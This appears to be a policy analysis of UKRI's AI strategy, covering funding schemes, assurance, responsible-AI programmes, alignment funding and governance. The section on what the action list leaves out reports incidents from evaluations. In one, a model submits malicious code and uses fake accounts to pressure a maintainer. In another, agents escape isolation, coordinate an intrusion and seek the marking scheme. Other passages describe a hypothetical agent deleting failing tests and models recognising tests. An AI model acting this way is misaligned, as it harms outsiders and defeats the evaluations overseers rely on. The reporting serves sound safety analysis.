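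UKRI is also changing its rules on intellectual property, such as patents and software that researchers create with its money. It wants more of the resulting products and profits to stay in the UK. In its delivery plan, UKRI promised new grant terms by November 2026, along with the first national register of university patents, where companies could look for inventions to use.

November has passed, and UKRI does not seem to have announced that the new terms are in force. Their effect will depend heavily on their wording. A mild version might require universities to have a plan for using their inventions in Britain. A strict version might require companies to get UKRI's permission before moving a patent abroad. The strict version could keep some technology in the country, but investors would pay less for shares in a company if they could not freely sell it to an American buyer.

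### Getting organisations to use AI

Hospitals and energy companies are cautious about buying AI, because a mistake could injure a patient or cut off someone's electricity. UKRI wants to reduce the time and cost of introducing AI in these settings by paying for testbeds and demonstrators, where organisations can try a system before they depend on it.

EnAcuity, for example, is working with Imperial College London, University College London and an NHS trust to test its imaging software on recordings of keyhole operations. Its grant pays for the testing, according to Imperial College London's *EnAcuity wins grant to bring AI-driven surgical imaging into operating theatres*. Testing on old recordings lets researchers find the software's mistakes without putting anyone at risk.

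Even if the results were good, hospital trusts would each have to find money for the software, connect it to their equipment and train their surgeons before they could use it routinely. To show that it has reduced deployment time, UKRI could measure how long hospitals take to go from a successful test to regular use.

An electricity company could test an AI system that predicts which substations will overload on a cold evening in much the same way. Engineers could run it on data from previous winters, then let it make live predictions for a year without controlling anything. They would give it some control only if it warned them earlier than their existing methods did, without too many false alarms.

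UKRI has given few details of such testbeds for energy. Its delivery plan gives budgets for only two clean energy programmes, £15 million for offshore wind and £20 million to help companies grow, and describes neither as an AI project. UKRI has been more specific about manufacturing, where it is spending £52 million on robotics adoption hubs. It is also setting up three programmes to support the use of AI in financial, professional and business services.

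Across the wider economy, only 23% of businesses said they used some form of AI in a late September 2025 survey by the Office for National Statistics, up from 9% two years earlier. The figure is probably higher now, because AI systems have improved greatly since then.

It is hard to tell from surveys like this how much difference AI makes, because they count a builder who uses a chatbot to write emails the same way as a manufacturer that has redesigned its whole production line. UKRI's goal of "measurable productivity gains" is therefore better than a target for the number of users, but harder to check. UKRI would need to compare similar companies with and without its support.

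In the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, promised that the UK would have the fastest AI adoption in the G7 group of large advanced economies. Fast growth is easier from a low starting point. A country where the share of businesses using AI rises from 10% to 20% has doubled its rate, but that rate is still half that of a country that stays at 40%.

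### Who runs the other funds

Ministers announced several other schemes for AI companies in 2026. These schemes are easy to confuse with UKRI's programme because many have similar aims and some support the same companies.

| Scheme | Size | Who runs it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI's AI budget for companies | £452 million over four years | UKRI, largely through Innovate UK | Grants and business support |
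| Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million, plus £60 million from October | Sovereign AI Unit | Investment in return for shares, and computing time |
| AI skills and adoption fund | £200 million | Central government | Training and help with using AI |
| Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme | £100 million | Sovereign AI Unit, with other public bodies | Contracts to develop products |
| Advance order for AI chips | £150 million | BIST, previously DSIT | Guaranteed sales |

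The Sovereign AI Fund invests in companies like a venture capital firm, so the government can profit if they succeed. It also gives start-ups up to one million GPU hours each on public supercomputers (National Technology News' *UK government launches £500m Sovereign AI fund*). The venture capitalist James Wise chairs the unit that runs the fund.

The fund's first investment was in Callosum, a Cambridge company whose software divides AI work among different kinds of chip. In August 2026 Callosum raised $100 million from investors that included the fund (Dina, 2026, *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper*). The fund has also invested in OLIX and Fractile, both of which then won government orders for their chips. The government is now both an investor in the two companies and their customer, so it needs to show that it chose their chips on merit. Lumai's order is some reassurance,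 because the December announcement does not list Lumai among the fund's investments.

The £200 million fund is mainly for organisations that want to use AI. The government announced it in June, a day after the hardware plan, when DSIT was in charge of AI policy. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) describes its purpose as training businesses and helping them adopt AI and expand its use. The fund overlaps with UKRI's work on adoption more than the other schemes do, so a small manufacturer might not know whether to approach the fund or UKRI.

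The £100 million procurement scheme pays companies to solve problems for public services. Its first four competitions opened on 31 August, each with a different public body:

- **NHS productivity:** the Department of Health and Social Care wants AI that can automate routine work and coordinate care.
- **Cheaper computing:** BIST and ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab want to make AI computing more efficient.
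- **Defence:** the Ministry of Defence wants secure ways to connect its data to advanced AI.
- **Security of AI agents:** the National Cyber Security Centre wants tools to test agents and limit the harm they can do.

Small companies often lose public contracts because they have too little revenue or too short a track record. According to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), the competition removes these barriers and can pay companies in advance. Companies also keep their intellectual property, so a business that builds a system for one hospital can sell it to others. This creates demand more directly than a research grant does, though a pilot contract does not oblige the NHS to buy the finished product.

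Other organisations will spend most of the money in the Treasury's package of 24 October. Besides £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, the package includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity companies. It also pays for an £18 million chip design academy, which Themis Prodromakis will lead at the University of Edinburgh (University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to host £18m UK Advanced Chip Design Academy*).

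Having several funders means that if Innovate UK turns down a good idea, the Sovereign AI Fund may still back it. But it also makes results harder to attribute. If a start-up receives a UKRI grant, sells shares to the Sovereign AI Fund and then raises £20 million from a private investor, both public bodies could claim to have attracted the whole £20 million. They should agree on how to divide the credit before either publishes a leverage ratio.

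### Companies that are sold or move abroad

Public support for AI companies may do Britain little good if the successful ones end up foreign-owned. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the Japanese company SoftBank bought the chip designers Arm in 2016 and Graphcore in 2024. Arm chose New York over London when it returned to the stock market in 2023. The government admits in its hardware plan that other countries too often commercialise British ideas.

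Shortly before the October Budget, technology executives warned that Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign technology companies without a comprehensive plan for its own, according to *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026). The executives are not neutral, since British AI companies would benefit from such a plan, but the government has used much the same argument for the Sovereign AI Fund.

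Grants are a weak defence against this. If a company received £1 million from Innovate UK and an American buyer later paid £500 million for it, UKRI would get no share of the price. A public fund that owned 2% of the company would receive £10 million. Neither the grant nor the 2% stake would be enough to prevent the sale, although ministers can block some takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which covers AI and advanced chips.

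There is also good evidence that companies can stay in the UK after foreign buyers acquire them. DeepMind still has its headquarters in London more than a decade after Google bought it, and its founder has since started Isomorphic Labs there. Arm remains in Cambridge, where it employs many of the engineers that newer chip companies need. Foreign buyers can also fund research on a scale that British investors rarely match. For example, Google's money helped DeepMind develop AlphaFold.

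The newer companies depend on foreign money too. Fractile's investors include CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, and the American firms Lightspeed and Redpoint. But £500 million buys only about a tenth of a company worth £5 billion, and Fractile is expanding in London and Bristol. Lumai planned to use some of its 2025 investment to grow in the United States, where many of its potential customers are. Companies can open offices abroad, including in California, without leaving their home country, as Playground Global has done in Britain.

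These companies are famous or unusually successful, so they are not good evidence of what usually happens. Foreign ownership matters most when Britain needs control over a technology, as in defence. For jobs and skills, where a company employs its engineers matters more than who owns it. UKRI could publish how many of the AI companies it has funded still do most of their research in Britain five years after funding, whoever owns them.

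## Responsible and trustworthy AI

The strategy's fifth priority area, "Championing responsible and trustworthy AI", should give cautious buyers such as hospitals good reason to trust AI. By 2031 UKRI wants:

- AI systems working in regulated sectors, with evidence that they are safe, fair and accountable
- policy, regulation and public trust that have adapted to AI, with help from UKRI-funded studies
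- a joint leading role for the UK on global standards for "safer, greener AI"

The outcome on regulated sectors is the easiest to check, because someone could count the systems. Public trust is a poor measure of UKRI's work, since one serious accident could reduce it regardless of what researchers had found. A good study might also show that people trust a particular system too much.

Committees of national standards bodies agree on most international standards. UKRI does not write standards, but it can fund the research behind them. For example, two companies might publish the energy their AI uses for each answer, with one counting only its chips and the other also counting cooling. A standard would set out what both should include, but researchers would first have to find out how much difference including cooling makes.

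### How assurance works

Assurance means producing evidence that a system does what its makers claim and having someone independent check it. UKRI gives RADAR, an AI system that detects faults in overhead railway lines, as an example of its successful past investments. If a company wanted to sell a similar system to a railway operator, it could go through four steps:

1. The company states a claim that a test could disprove. "It finds dangerous faults" is too vague. A better claim is that a camera on a train will detect at least 99% of damaged wires within two seconds, by day or night, at up to 125 miles per hour.
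2. Engineers test the claim on recordings of faults that the system has never processed before. If it detects all of 299 faults, they can be 95% confident that its true detection rate is at least 99%, because a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05).
3. The company writes a safety case, a document that sets out the claim, the evidence and the known limits. If none of the recordings shows heavy snow, for example, the operator needs another way to inspect the line in winter.
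4. An independent assessor reads the safety case, repeats some of the tests and looks for dangers that the company has missed.

The amount of testing needed for the second step grows quickly. Supporting a claim of 99.9% would take 2,995 faults without a miss. Real faults are rare, so engineers would have to stage or simulate many of them, then show that the simulated faults resemble real ones.

The company also has to repeat some of this work whenever it updates the system. UKRI promises "assurance toolchains", sets of tools for this work, which would be particularly useful if they could identify which tests to repeat after an update.

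### Research on responsible AI

UKRI funds two large programmes on responsible AI that predate the strategy. Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) brings researchers from the arts, humanities and social sciences into work on AI. Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor direct it at the University of Edinburgh, in partnership with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. According to UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, the programme runs from October 2022 to May 2029. Edinburgh Innovations puts its budget at £15.9 million.

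In May 2024 BRAID announced 17 fellows from British universities, each working with an outside organisation on a practical question about AI, using expertise in subjects such as copyright law and data ethics. Seven more fellowships followed in 2025 to support policy and regulation in government departments and agencies (British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships*). The hosts include DSIT, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which several regulators coordinate their work.

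A researcher inside a department can answer a question while officials are still writing the policy, whereas a journal article might arrive two years too late. But a fellow who depends on officials for access may hesitate to criticise them in public. In its launch statement, UKRI listed the fellows' hosts and subjects but did not name any decision they had changed.

BRAID also funds projects that demonstrate responsible AI. The Arts and Humanities Research Council expects researchers to design and run them with partners outside universities (UKRI's *BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators*).

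The larger programme is Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), which the University of Southampton leads. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* puts UKRI's investment at £31 million over five years, while RAi UK's own more recent figure is £35 million. The difference may be the £4 million for responsible AI in specific settings that the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024) mentions. RAi UK's main research grants total £10.5 million and fund a few "keystone" projects, including one on AI in policing and the courts.

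RAi UK's *PROBabLE Futures* project published its main findings in June 2026. Its researchers identified 70 AI tools that the criminal justice system in England and Wales was using, testing or developing. They found that adoption was outpacing governance and that the people meant to check the systems' work too often did so in name only.

They also warned about errors that build up when one system's output becomes another's input. Suppose one tool identifies a suspect, a second estimates the risk of reoffending and a third summarises the case for a prosecutor. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right in only 73% of cases. A separate safety case for each tool could easily miss this.

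The researchers made 26 recommendations to the Home Office, the Crown Prosecution Service and others. UKRI wants regulators to use this kind of evidence, and could measure its success by counting how many of the recommendations those bodies adopt.

Another RAi UK project studies software that listens to conversations in NHS clinics. The researchers are working with an NHS trust in South Warwickshire to measure the software's costs and benefits to the trust (RAi UK).

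Together the two programmes cost about £9 million a year, just over 2% of UKRI's average annual AI budget. RAi UK's five-year programme should end in 2028 and BRAID's funding ends in 2029, so UKRI will need to extend or replace both if it wants their work to continue until 2031.

UKRI has promised that BRAID will provide new training in responsible AI for small and medium-sized companies in 2026-27. The delivery plan does not include the training's cost or the number of companies it will reach. Such training is needed because a recruitment agency with twelve staff, for example, might use AI to sort job applications without knowing how to check whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

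BRAID could build on a project, completed in May 2025, on responsible use of generative AI by small companies in the UK, Nigeria, Kenya and Zimbabwe. Bernd Stahl of the University of Nottingham led the project (RAi UK's *RAISE*).

### What UKRI funds on alignment

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to make a piece of software pass all its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. The agent is skilled enough to do the job, but it has pursued the wrong aim.

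UKRI's most visible contribution is to the Alignment Project, a fund that the AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. UKRI was one of the original backers, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The initial £15 million was a significant sum for alignment research. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had funded about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight the year before (Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*).

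The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Neither announcement gives UKRI's share. Deane described EPSRC's role in July 2025 as "coordinating our efforts" with AISI and other partners, so some of UKRI's support may be staff time and expertise rather than cash.

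More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. AISI invited 101 of them to submit full proposals and funded 60, as it explained in AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is a success rate of at most 7.5%. The winners include:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
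- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University, who are testing a training method with more predictable results. If it works, developers could find it easier to steer a model away from unwanted behaviour.
- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues, who are using economic theory to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget.

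All three teams have leaders in North America. This is reasonable for alignment, because a good method would protect people in Britain wherever its inventors worked, but it does less to build up research groups at British universities.

UKRI had a clearer role in AISI's earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants, which funded research on the dangers of using AI throughout society. EPSRC and Innovate UK led the assessment of more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers helped cut these to 82. An expert panel then judged the shortlist, and AISI made the final choice (AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*). The 20 winners received up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. One team is studying AI in dangerous workplaces, and another is studying the risks of developing self-driving vehicles with artificial data.

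Some of UKRI's ordinary grants also support alignment research. Its explainable AI call, for instance, could fund research on whether a model's explanations of its outputs accurately describe how it produced them. UKRI has not published a total for alignment, so it is unclear whether it spends £1 million or £10 million a year.

The Alignment Project's future is less certain than it was in February, when the government promised a second round for the summer. By August applications were closed, and AISI said a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants (AISI's *The Alignment Project*).

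### What the action list leaves out

In her foreword, Deane names four issues that the UK must understand to use AI safely: alignment, environmental impact, malicious use and appropriate regulation. UKRI later promises greener computing and closer work with regulators. The strategy does not mention alignment or malicious use again, although UKRI does plan to support the use of AI in cyber defence. The technical research that UKRI lists under responsible AI is on "assurance, safety, explainability, bias mitigation".

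UKRI's staff will use the list of actions when they decide which calls to publish, and they can more easily overlook a subject that the list doesn't mention, such as alignment. However, "safety" can include alignment, and nothing in the strategy prevents an alignment researcher from applying for a grant.

Assurance also cannot replace alignment. The calculation with 299 railway faults assumes that the system works the same way in a test as on the line. That holds for a camera that detects broken wires, because it cannot recognise a test, but an AI agent may recognise one and behave differently.

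In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm.

AISI then replayed the scenario and described the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

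In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

If an agent can recognise a test or look for the marking scheme, a perfect score in 299 trials is weak evidence that it is safe. Companies will want to use such agents in hospitals, banks and power networks long before 2031. UKRI cannot deliver "validated, assured systems" of this kind unless someone makes the tests reliable, which is partly an alignment problem.

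Malicious use is a more immediate concern for UKRI's own projects. In 2022 the drug discovery researcher Fabio Urbina and his colleagues changed a model to generate toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. The government's mission to develop drugs in 100 days depends on better toxicity models, which could be misused in the same way.

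UKRI has promised to give the AI projects it funds tools and training for responsible development, "mandated where appropriate". On that basis, it could require every team that builds a model of toxicity or disease to have an outside expert assess the risk of misuse before releasing the model.

### The AI Security Institute and its money

AISI does much of the government's work on the most serious risks from AI. It tests leading models before companies release them, advises ministers and carries out its own research (AISI). It has more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI was part of DSIT when the strategy appeared, but the government has since moved it to the Cabinet Office.

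| Programme | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 allocation | £240 million | 2026-27 to 2029-30 |
| AISI, October 2026 addition | £120 million | Not specified |
| Responsible AI UK | £31 million or £35 million | Five years from 2023 |
| Alignment Project, including private money | £27 million | First round |
| BRAID | £15.9 million | October 2022 to May 2029 |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £4 million | One-year projects |

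In its 2025 allocation, DSIT cut AISI's annual budget from £66 million in 2025-26 to £60 million and kept it there for four years, to "maintain current operations". At 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029-30 will buy what about £57 million buys in 2026-27. The government therefore planned a gradual real-terms cut to its main AI safety body while UKRI's annual AI budget more than doubled.

HM Treasury intends the extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, and UKRI's strategy also covers such standards. If AISI spends the money by March 2030, it will have £360 million over the four years, 50% more than DSIT had planned. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to growing concern after security incidents in tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

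AISI relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In July 2025, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that a lack of access to the models' parameters and training data had limited AISI's tests, which did not certify a model as safe. A hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic system therefore needs separate evidence about that system and how its doctors will use it.

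### Should UKRI reserve money for safety?

UKRI has no budget line for research on AI safety or responsible AI. It could set aside a fixed share of the £1.6 billion for this research, or leave most of it to the AI Security Institute (AISI).

AISI has several advantages as the main centre for safety research. It can test models before companies release them, and it can act quickly. It published its analysis of the Claude Mythos 5 incident about three months after the test, while projects under UKRI's explainable AI call will start about six months after UKRI published the call.

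Reserving a share of funding for safety could also achieve less than intended, because almost any researcher can describe a project as making AI more trustworthy. If UKRI reserved £20 million a year, a chemist might add an error estimate to an existing model and apply for some of the money. Spending labelled as safety would rise, but researchers would mostly do the same work as before.

But AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all support its Alignment Project. University researchers with public grants can more easily publish findings that embarrass a company or the government. AISI's plans can also change quickly, as they did for applicants waiting for the second alignment round.

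AISI also needs skilled people, and UKRI is better placed to train them. A doctoral student needs about four years of secure funding and a supervisor whose research will last that long, which one-off grants from AISI do not provide.

UKRI's £3-for-£1 investment target is another reason to protect safety research. A company may invest in a faster model, but it has little reason to pay for a study that finds the model unsafe. RAi UK (2025) estimated that it had secured at least £3 million in follow-on funding, or about 10p for each pound of UKRI's £31 million. UKRI could accept a lower ratio for safety research, but managers trying to meet the target will be tempted to fund other work.

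UKRI also wants Britain to lead in agentic AI. Because its funding helps make agents more capable, it makes sense for UKRI to pay for some of the research on keeping them under control.

The case for a reserved share is stronger, provided the share is modest and UKRI defines it narrowly. If UKRI set aside 5% of its AI budget from April 2027, it would have about £18 million in the first year and £26 million in 2029-30. The three-year total of £67 million would pay for about 150 projects at £450,000 each, the average size of an Alignment Project grant.

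To prevent relabelling, UKRI could limit the money to a short list of problems, such as how to test an agent that can tell when it is being tested, or how to supervise a thousand agents working together. AISI's staff could help to write the list and give researchers access to models, while UKRI's reviewers chose the projects. If too few good proposals arrived in a year, UKRI could return the unspent money to the rest of its AI programme.

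## How the programme is run and how its results will be judged

The people who run UKRI's AI programme have many decisions to make, including whether to reserve money for safety research. They answer to UKRI's Board and, since July 2026, to a different government department from the one that helped plan the programme.

### Who is in charge

Research councils used to design their own AI schemes. A team developing AI to read heart scans might have applied to the MRC for the medical research, EPSRC for the computing and Innovate UK for the product, each with its own rules and deadlines. The AI programme is meant to replace this with a single chain of command. UKRI's five-year strategy lists it as one of 15 priority programmes planned to start in 2026 (UKRI, 2026).

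| Role | Who | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Responsible Owner | Charlotte Deane, as of June 2026 | Answers for the programme as a whole |
| Programme director | Appointed by July 2026, but not named in the delivery plan | Oversees the first investments, coordinates existing ones and plans the rest |
| Programme board | Senior UKRI staff, officials from the UK and devolved governments, independent experts | Oversees priorities and the balance between investments |
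| Cross-council teams | Staff from several councils | Carry out the programme |

Chapman, as UKRI's accounting officer, answers for how the whole organisation spends public money.

With one person in charge, councils can't blame one another if the programme fails. But Deane also heads EPSRC, which funds most computer science, so the board's independent members will be important when EPSRC's plans compete with another council's. The government officials on the board can help set priorities, but under the Haldane principle they should let expert reviewers choose the projects.

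Some subjects belong to two programmes. AI for film production, for example, could come under AI or the creative industries, so UKRI is giving each of these programmes more representation on the other's board.

The UKRI Board discussed the AI programme in detail on 18 March 2026, a month after the strategy came out. In the minutes, UKRI (2026) acknowledged that there was "currently no complete view of UKRI's total investment in AI". It knew the size of its two AI budget lines, but not how much its other grants added. Board members were also worried about fragmented effort, limited computing power and too few staff for so large a portfolio. Deane was looking for staff who could move from other parts of UKRI.

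Chapman had described a simpler structure in January. According to the minutes that UKRI (2026) published of that month's meeting, he expected the strategy to have three parts:

- a "frontier" institute, on one site or several
- applied research, with a key role for the Alan Turing Institute
- turning research into products, led by the Hartree Centre, which helps companies use advanced computing

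The published strategy has six priority areas and mentions neither organisation. The laboratories at UCL and Oxford look much like the frontier institute that Chapman described, but the strategy does not name anyone responsible for each area. The earlier version would have made it easier to see who had failed if, for example, few research results became products.

### From a phrase in the strategy to a grant

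One of the five fields in which UKRI wants Britain to lead is "sustainable models". UKRI has turned that phrase into a call for research worth up to £10 million, *Transformative sustainable AI technologies (Grant)*, in several steps:

1. **Choosing what to fund.** The AI programme decided to start with speculative research that could make future AI much more efficient. It hopes to follow this with a broader programme.
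2. **Narrowing the subject.** Staff drew on a 2025 report by the Royal Academy of Engineering and limited the call to new technology. A study of how data centres affect nearby towns would not qualify, even though UKRI's definition of sustainable AI includes effects on communities.
3. **Making a business case.** This document explains why the spending is needed, what it will cost and how UKRI will manage it. UKRI published the call before the full business case had approval, so applicants could do weeks of work for nothing.
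4. **Reviewing the proposals.** UKRI uses distributed peer review, as in the explainable AI call. A team that misses the deadline for its reviews is normally out of the competition. An algorithm assigns the reviews so that nobody can improve their own ranking by giving rivals low scores.
5. **Choosing the winners.** UKRI makes the final decision and may depart from the ranking to cover a wider range of subjects.

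The projects start on 1 February 2027, almost a year after UKRI published the strategy, and last up to two years. The money would pay for about 20 projects of the maximum size allowed.

As with its explainable AI grants, UKRI does not expect new models or companies within two years. It also tells applicants not to focus on comparing a method's performance with that of existing ones (benchmarking). This gives researchers room for unusual ideas, but will make it hard to tell whether the £10 million has made AI more sustainable. UKRI could solve this by paying one independent team to measure the energy use of every promising method in the same way.

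UKRI lists some calls in advance in *Future research and innovation funding opportunities*, which it updates every three months. The September 2026 edition included the £5 million call for AI across science and engineering, with a provisional maximum grant of £195,160. UKRI raised this to £200,000 in the full notice.

### The missing AI delivery plan

By early December, UKRI did not appear to have published the separate delivery plan it promised for the AI strategy in February 2026. Its delivery plan for the whole organisation, published in July alongside its five-year strategy, includes a short passage on AI.

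UKRI may have decided that this passage was enough, because it is replacing nine separate delivery plans with one. But the passage covers only 2026-27, and the directors of the priority programmes were still working on their longer-term investment plans. These are its main commitments:

| Priority area | Commitment for 2026-27 | Numerical target |
|---|---|---|
| New AI systems | Fund the two new laboratories and curiosity-driven research | None |
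| AI in research | Give postgraduate students access to AI training | At least 90% of those UKRI funds |
| Skills | Train people in AI hardware and chip design, and continue fellowships | None |
| Innovation and adoption | Support AI hardware and early-stage AI companies | None |
| Responsible AI | Train small companies, and support work on global standards | None |
| Data and infrastructure | Open new National Compute Resources | At least four |

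The five-year strategy repeats the six priority areas and includes AI in a £4 billion budget for digital and other technologies, with AI making up about 40%. It also changes one of the aims. In February, the aim was for UKRI-backed research to "position the UK as a global leader" in the five fields. By July, it was for UKRI's investments to "maintain" that position. Neither document gives figures to show whether the UK already leads, so it is unclear whether UKRI has to keep a lead or close a gap.

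The five-year strategy ends with a list of milestones for each year. The new National Compute Resources are due to open by 2027 and the Edinburgh supercomputer in 2028, but the list has nothing specific to AI for 2029, 2030 or 2031.

In *Our response to the publication of UKRI's five-year strategy* (13 July 2026), the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, welcomed UKRI's emphasis on an efficient research system. The medical charity Wellcome was also positive, but said UKRI would have to choose where to focus.

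### Which of the 2031 outcomes anyone could check

The AI strategy's 19 outcomes differ in how easily someone could tell whether UKRI had achieved them. Some could fit more than one row of this table, but most are fairly easy to place.

| How someone could check | Outcomes | Examples | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the thing promised | 4 | Assured AI systems in regulated sectors; reusable datasets; new models built with public computing power | How many would be enough |
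| Measure a change | 10 | More technical experts; shorter deployment times in the NHS; lower emissions from computing facilities | A starting figure, a target and a source of data |
| No obvious test | 5 | Global leadership in five fields; "commercially fluent, policy-literate leaders"; public trust that has "adapted" to AI | A definition |

Four outcomes are easy to check, but UKRI could also meet them easily. It could claim success with a few assured systems, even if thousands of others had no supporting evidence.

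The ten outcomes that describe a change are the most useful, and UKRI could still repair them. One of them is "reduced deployment time and cost in NHS, climate, food and energy systems". A measurable version for the NHS, with invented figures, might read:

> By 31 December 2031, at least half of the AI systems that pass a UKRI-funded trial in one NHS trust will be in routine use in five trusts within 18 months. In 2026 this took 36 months.

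This version specifies what to count, the starting point, the target and the deadline. UKRI would also need a source of data, such as a yearly report from each company that has had a successful trial. It could compare these systems with similar ones it had not funded to find out whether its support had an effect.

The new wording also reveals a timing problem. A system can't be judged against the target until 18 months after its trial, so only trials that end by June 2030, three months after the current funding runs out, can count. UKRI would therefore have to start most of the trials in the next two years or so, and measure the baseline now, while hospitals still have good records of earlier projects.

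UKRI already sets targets like this for its own work, with figures and dates that people can check. In 2025-26, its median decision time for grants on topics it had chosen was 127 days, and it wants to cut this to 120 days in 2026-27 and 60 days by 2030-31.

UKRI's data on research results are less reliable. In January the Board asked why the number of publications from UKRI-funded research seemed to have fallen, and staff thought late records might be part of the reason. In March it discussed similar doubts about a reported decline in spin-outs. UKRI has since appointed a data officer, and it is using automated text analysis to sort grant applications by subject. The sorting could finally show how much UKRI spends on AI, although staff would have to decide whether to include projects in other fields that use AI as a tool, such as a biology project that uses a chatbot.

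UKRI plans to base its evaluations of the priority programmes on logic models, which set out how spending should lead to a result. For instance, a grant pays for a hospital trial of an AI system, the trial produces evidence, other hospitals buy the system, and patients get their test results sooner. If the trial succeeds but no other hospital buys the system, the evaluators know where the plan failed. UKRI could publish the logic model for AI before it spends most of the money, so that nobody can adjust the expected results afterwards.

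### UKRI's reasons for staying flexible

UKRI says it wants to remain "agile to technological, economic and security shifts". At the March meeting, Board members suggested that AI was developing too fast for the usual procedures and encouraged UKRI to find quicker ones. The delivery plan describes 2026-27 as a foundational year in which programme boards will learn and adjust their plans.

This is sensible for AI. Suppose UKRI pays for a three-year project to make language models run on phones, and after a year a company gives away a model that does this well. UKRI should be able to end the project and spend the remaining money on something else. BOLD and SOFAIR must pass a review before receiving their larger grants, which gives UKRI a similar choice.

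UKRI does not have complete freedom to move money, and in January it was still waiting for DSIT to confirm in writing how much it could move between its main budget headings. Business cases also take time. Deane and the Board's investment committee discussed simplifying them for AI and other critical technologies that month. The committee's chair said that infrastructure projects still required a great many detailed business cases.

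But UKRI can keep its spending flexible and still set specific outcomes. It has promised measurable targets and deadlines for each challenge in its £500 million R&D Missions Accelerator Programme, which works on problems such as knife crime. It also expects to stop projects early if they are not delivering. UKRI could do the same in the AI programme, for example by keeping the target for NHS deployment while changing which systems it pays to test.

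Clear interim results would also help UKRI get more money. The next spending review is due in 2027, when the sustainable AI projects will have been running for less than a year and the 2031 outcomes will be about four years away. The Treasury will therefore have to judge the programme mainly on its plans and early signs of progress.

### What past spending has returned

The government estimates that every £1 of public research spending brings £8 in net economic benefits over the long term. *Capabilities to deliver purposeful public investment in research* (2026), published by the higher education think tank HEPI, attributes the estimate to DSIT.

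Economists usually estimate such returns by comparing research spending with later productivity growth, because nobody can trace the effects of every grant. They work out how much each £1 adds to the economy per year, then add up the years, giving less weight to later benefits. In a 2014 study, the economist Jonathan Haskel and his colleagues estimated the annual return on public research at about 20%, or 20p a year for each £1.

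The estimated return depends heavily on the assumptions. At the Treasury's usual discount rate of 3.5% a year, 20p a year for ever is worth £5.71 today (0.20 ÷ 0.035), or £4.71 after subtracting the original £1. For a net benefit of £8, the research would have to add about 32p a year. If those benefits started ten years later, the net benefit would fall to about £5.40. Economists can also get a higher figure by including the private research that public spending encourages.

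The return on a larger AI budget could also differ from this average. UKRI presumably funds the best proposals first, so each additional £1 may return less than the one before. It could instead return more if AI research has been short of money.

In its delivery plan, UKRI gives an even higher return, about £14.80 for each £1, for Higher Education Innovation Funding, which helps universities work with companies and commercialise their research. But a university office that sells licences for new drugs depends on other grants to pay the scientists who discover them, so the higher return doesn't mean that UKRI should move money from research into this fund.

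UKRI cites no evaluation of its earlier AI programmes in the AI strategy, the delivery plan or the five-year strategy. It relies on success stories such as Oxa, which makes self-driving software. These show that public money can help produce a successful company, but not how often it does, because UKRI chose the examples after they had succeeded.

UKRI has better evidence on how to award grants. In a 2025 pilot of distributed peer review, the method used in the sustainable AI call, the time from the application deadline to a decision fell by 53% to 65%, though faster decisions do not show that reviewers chose better projects. UKRI is now expanding the method across the research councils.

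Auditors and MPs have repeatedly found some of the same weaknesses in UKRI. In 2021 the Commons Public Accounts Committee examined the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, an earlier UKRI programme that directed research towards government priorities, including AI and robotics. It concluded that UKRI and its sponsor department took too long to approve projects. In 2025 the National Audit Office criticised UKRI for having vague objectives.

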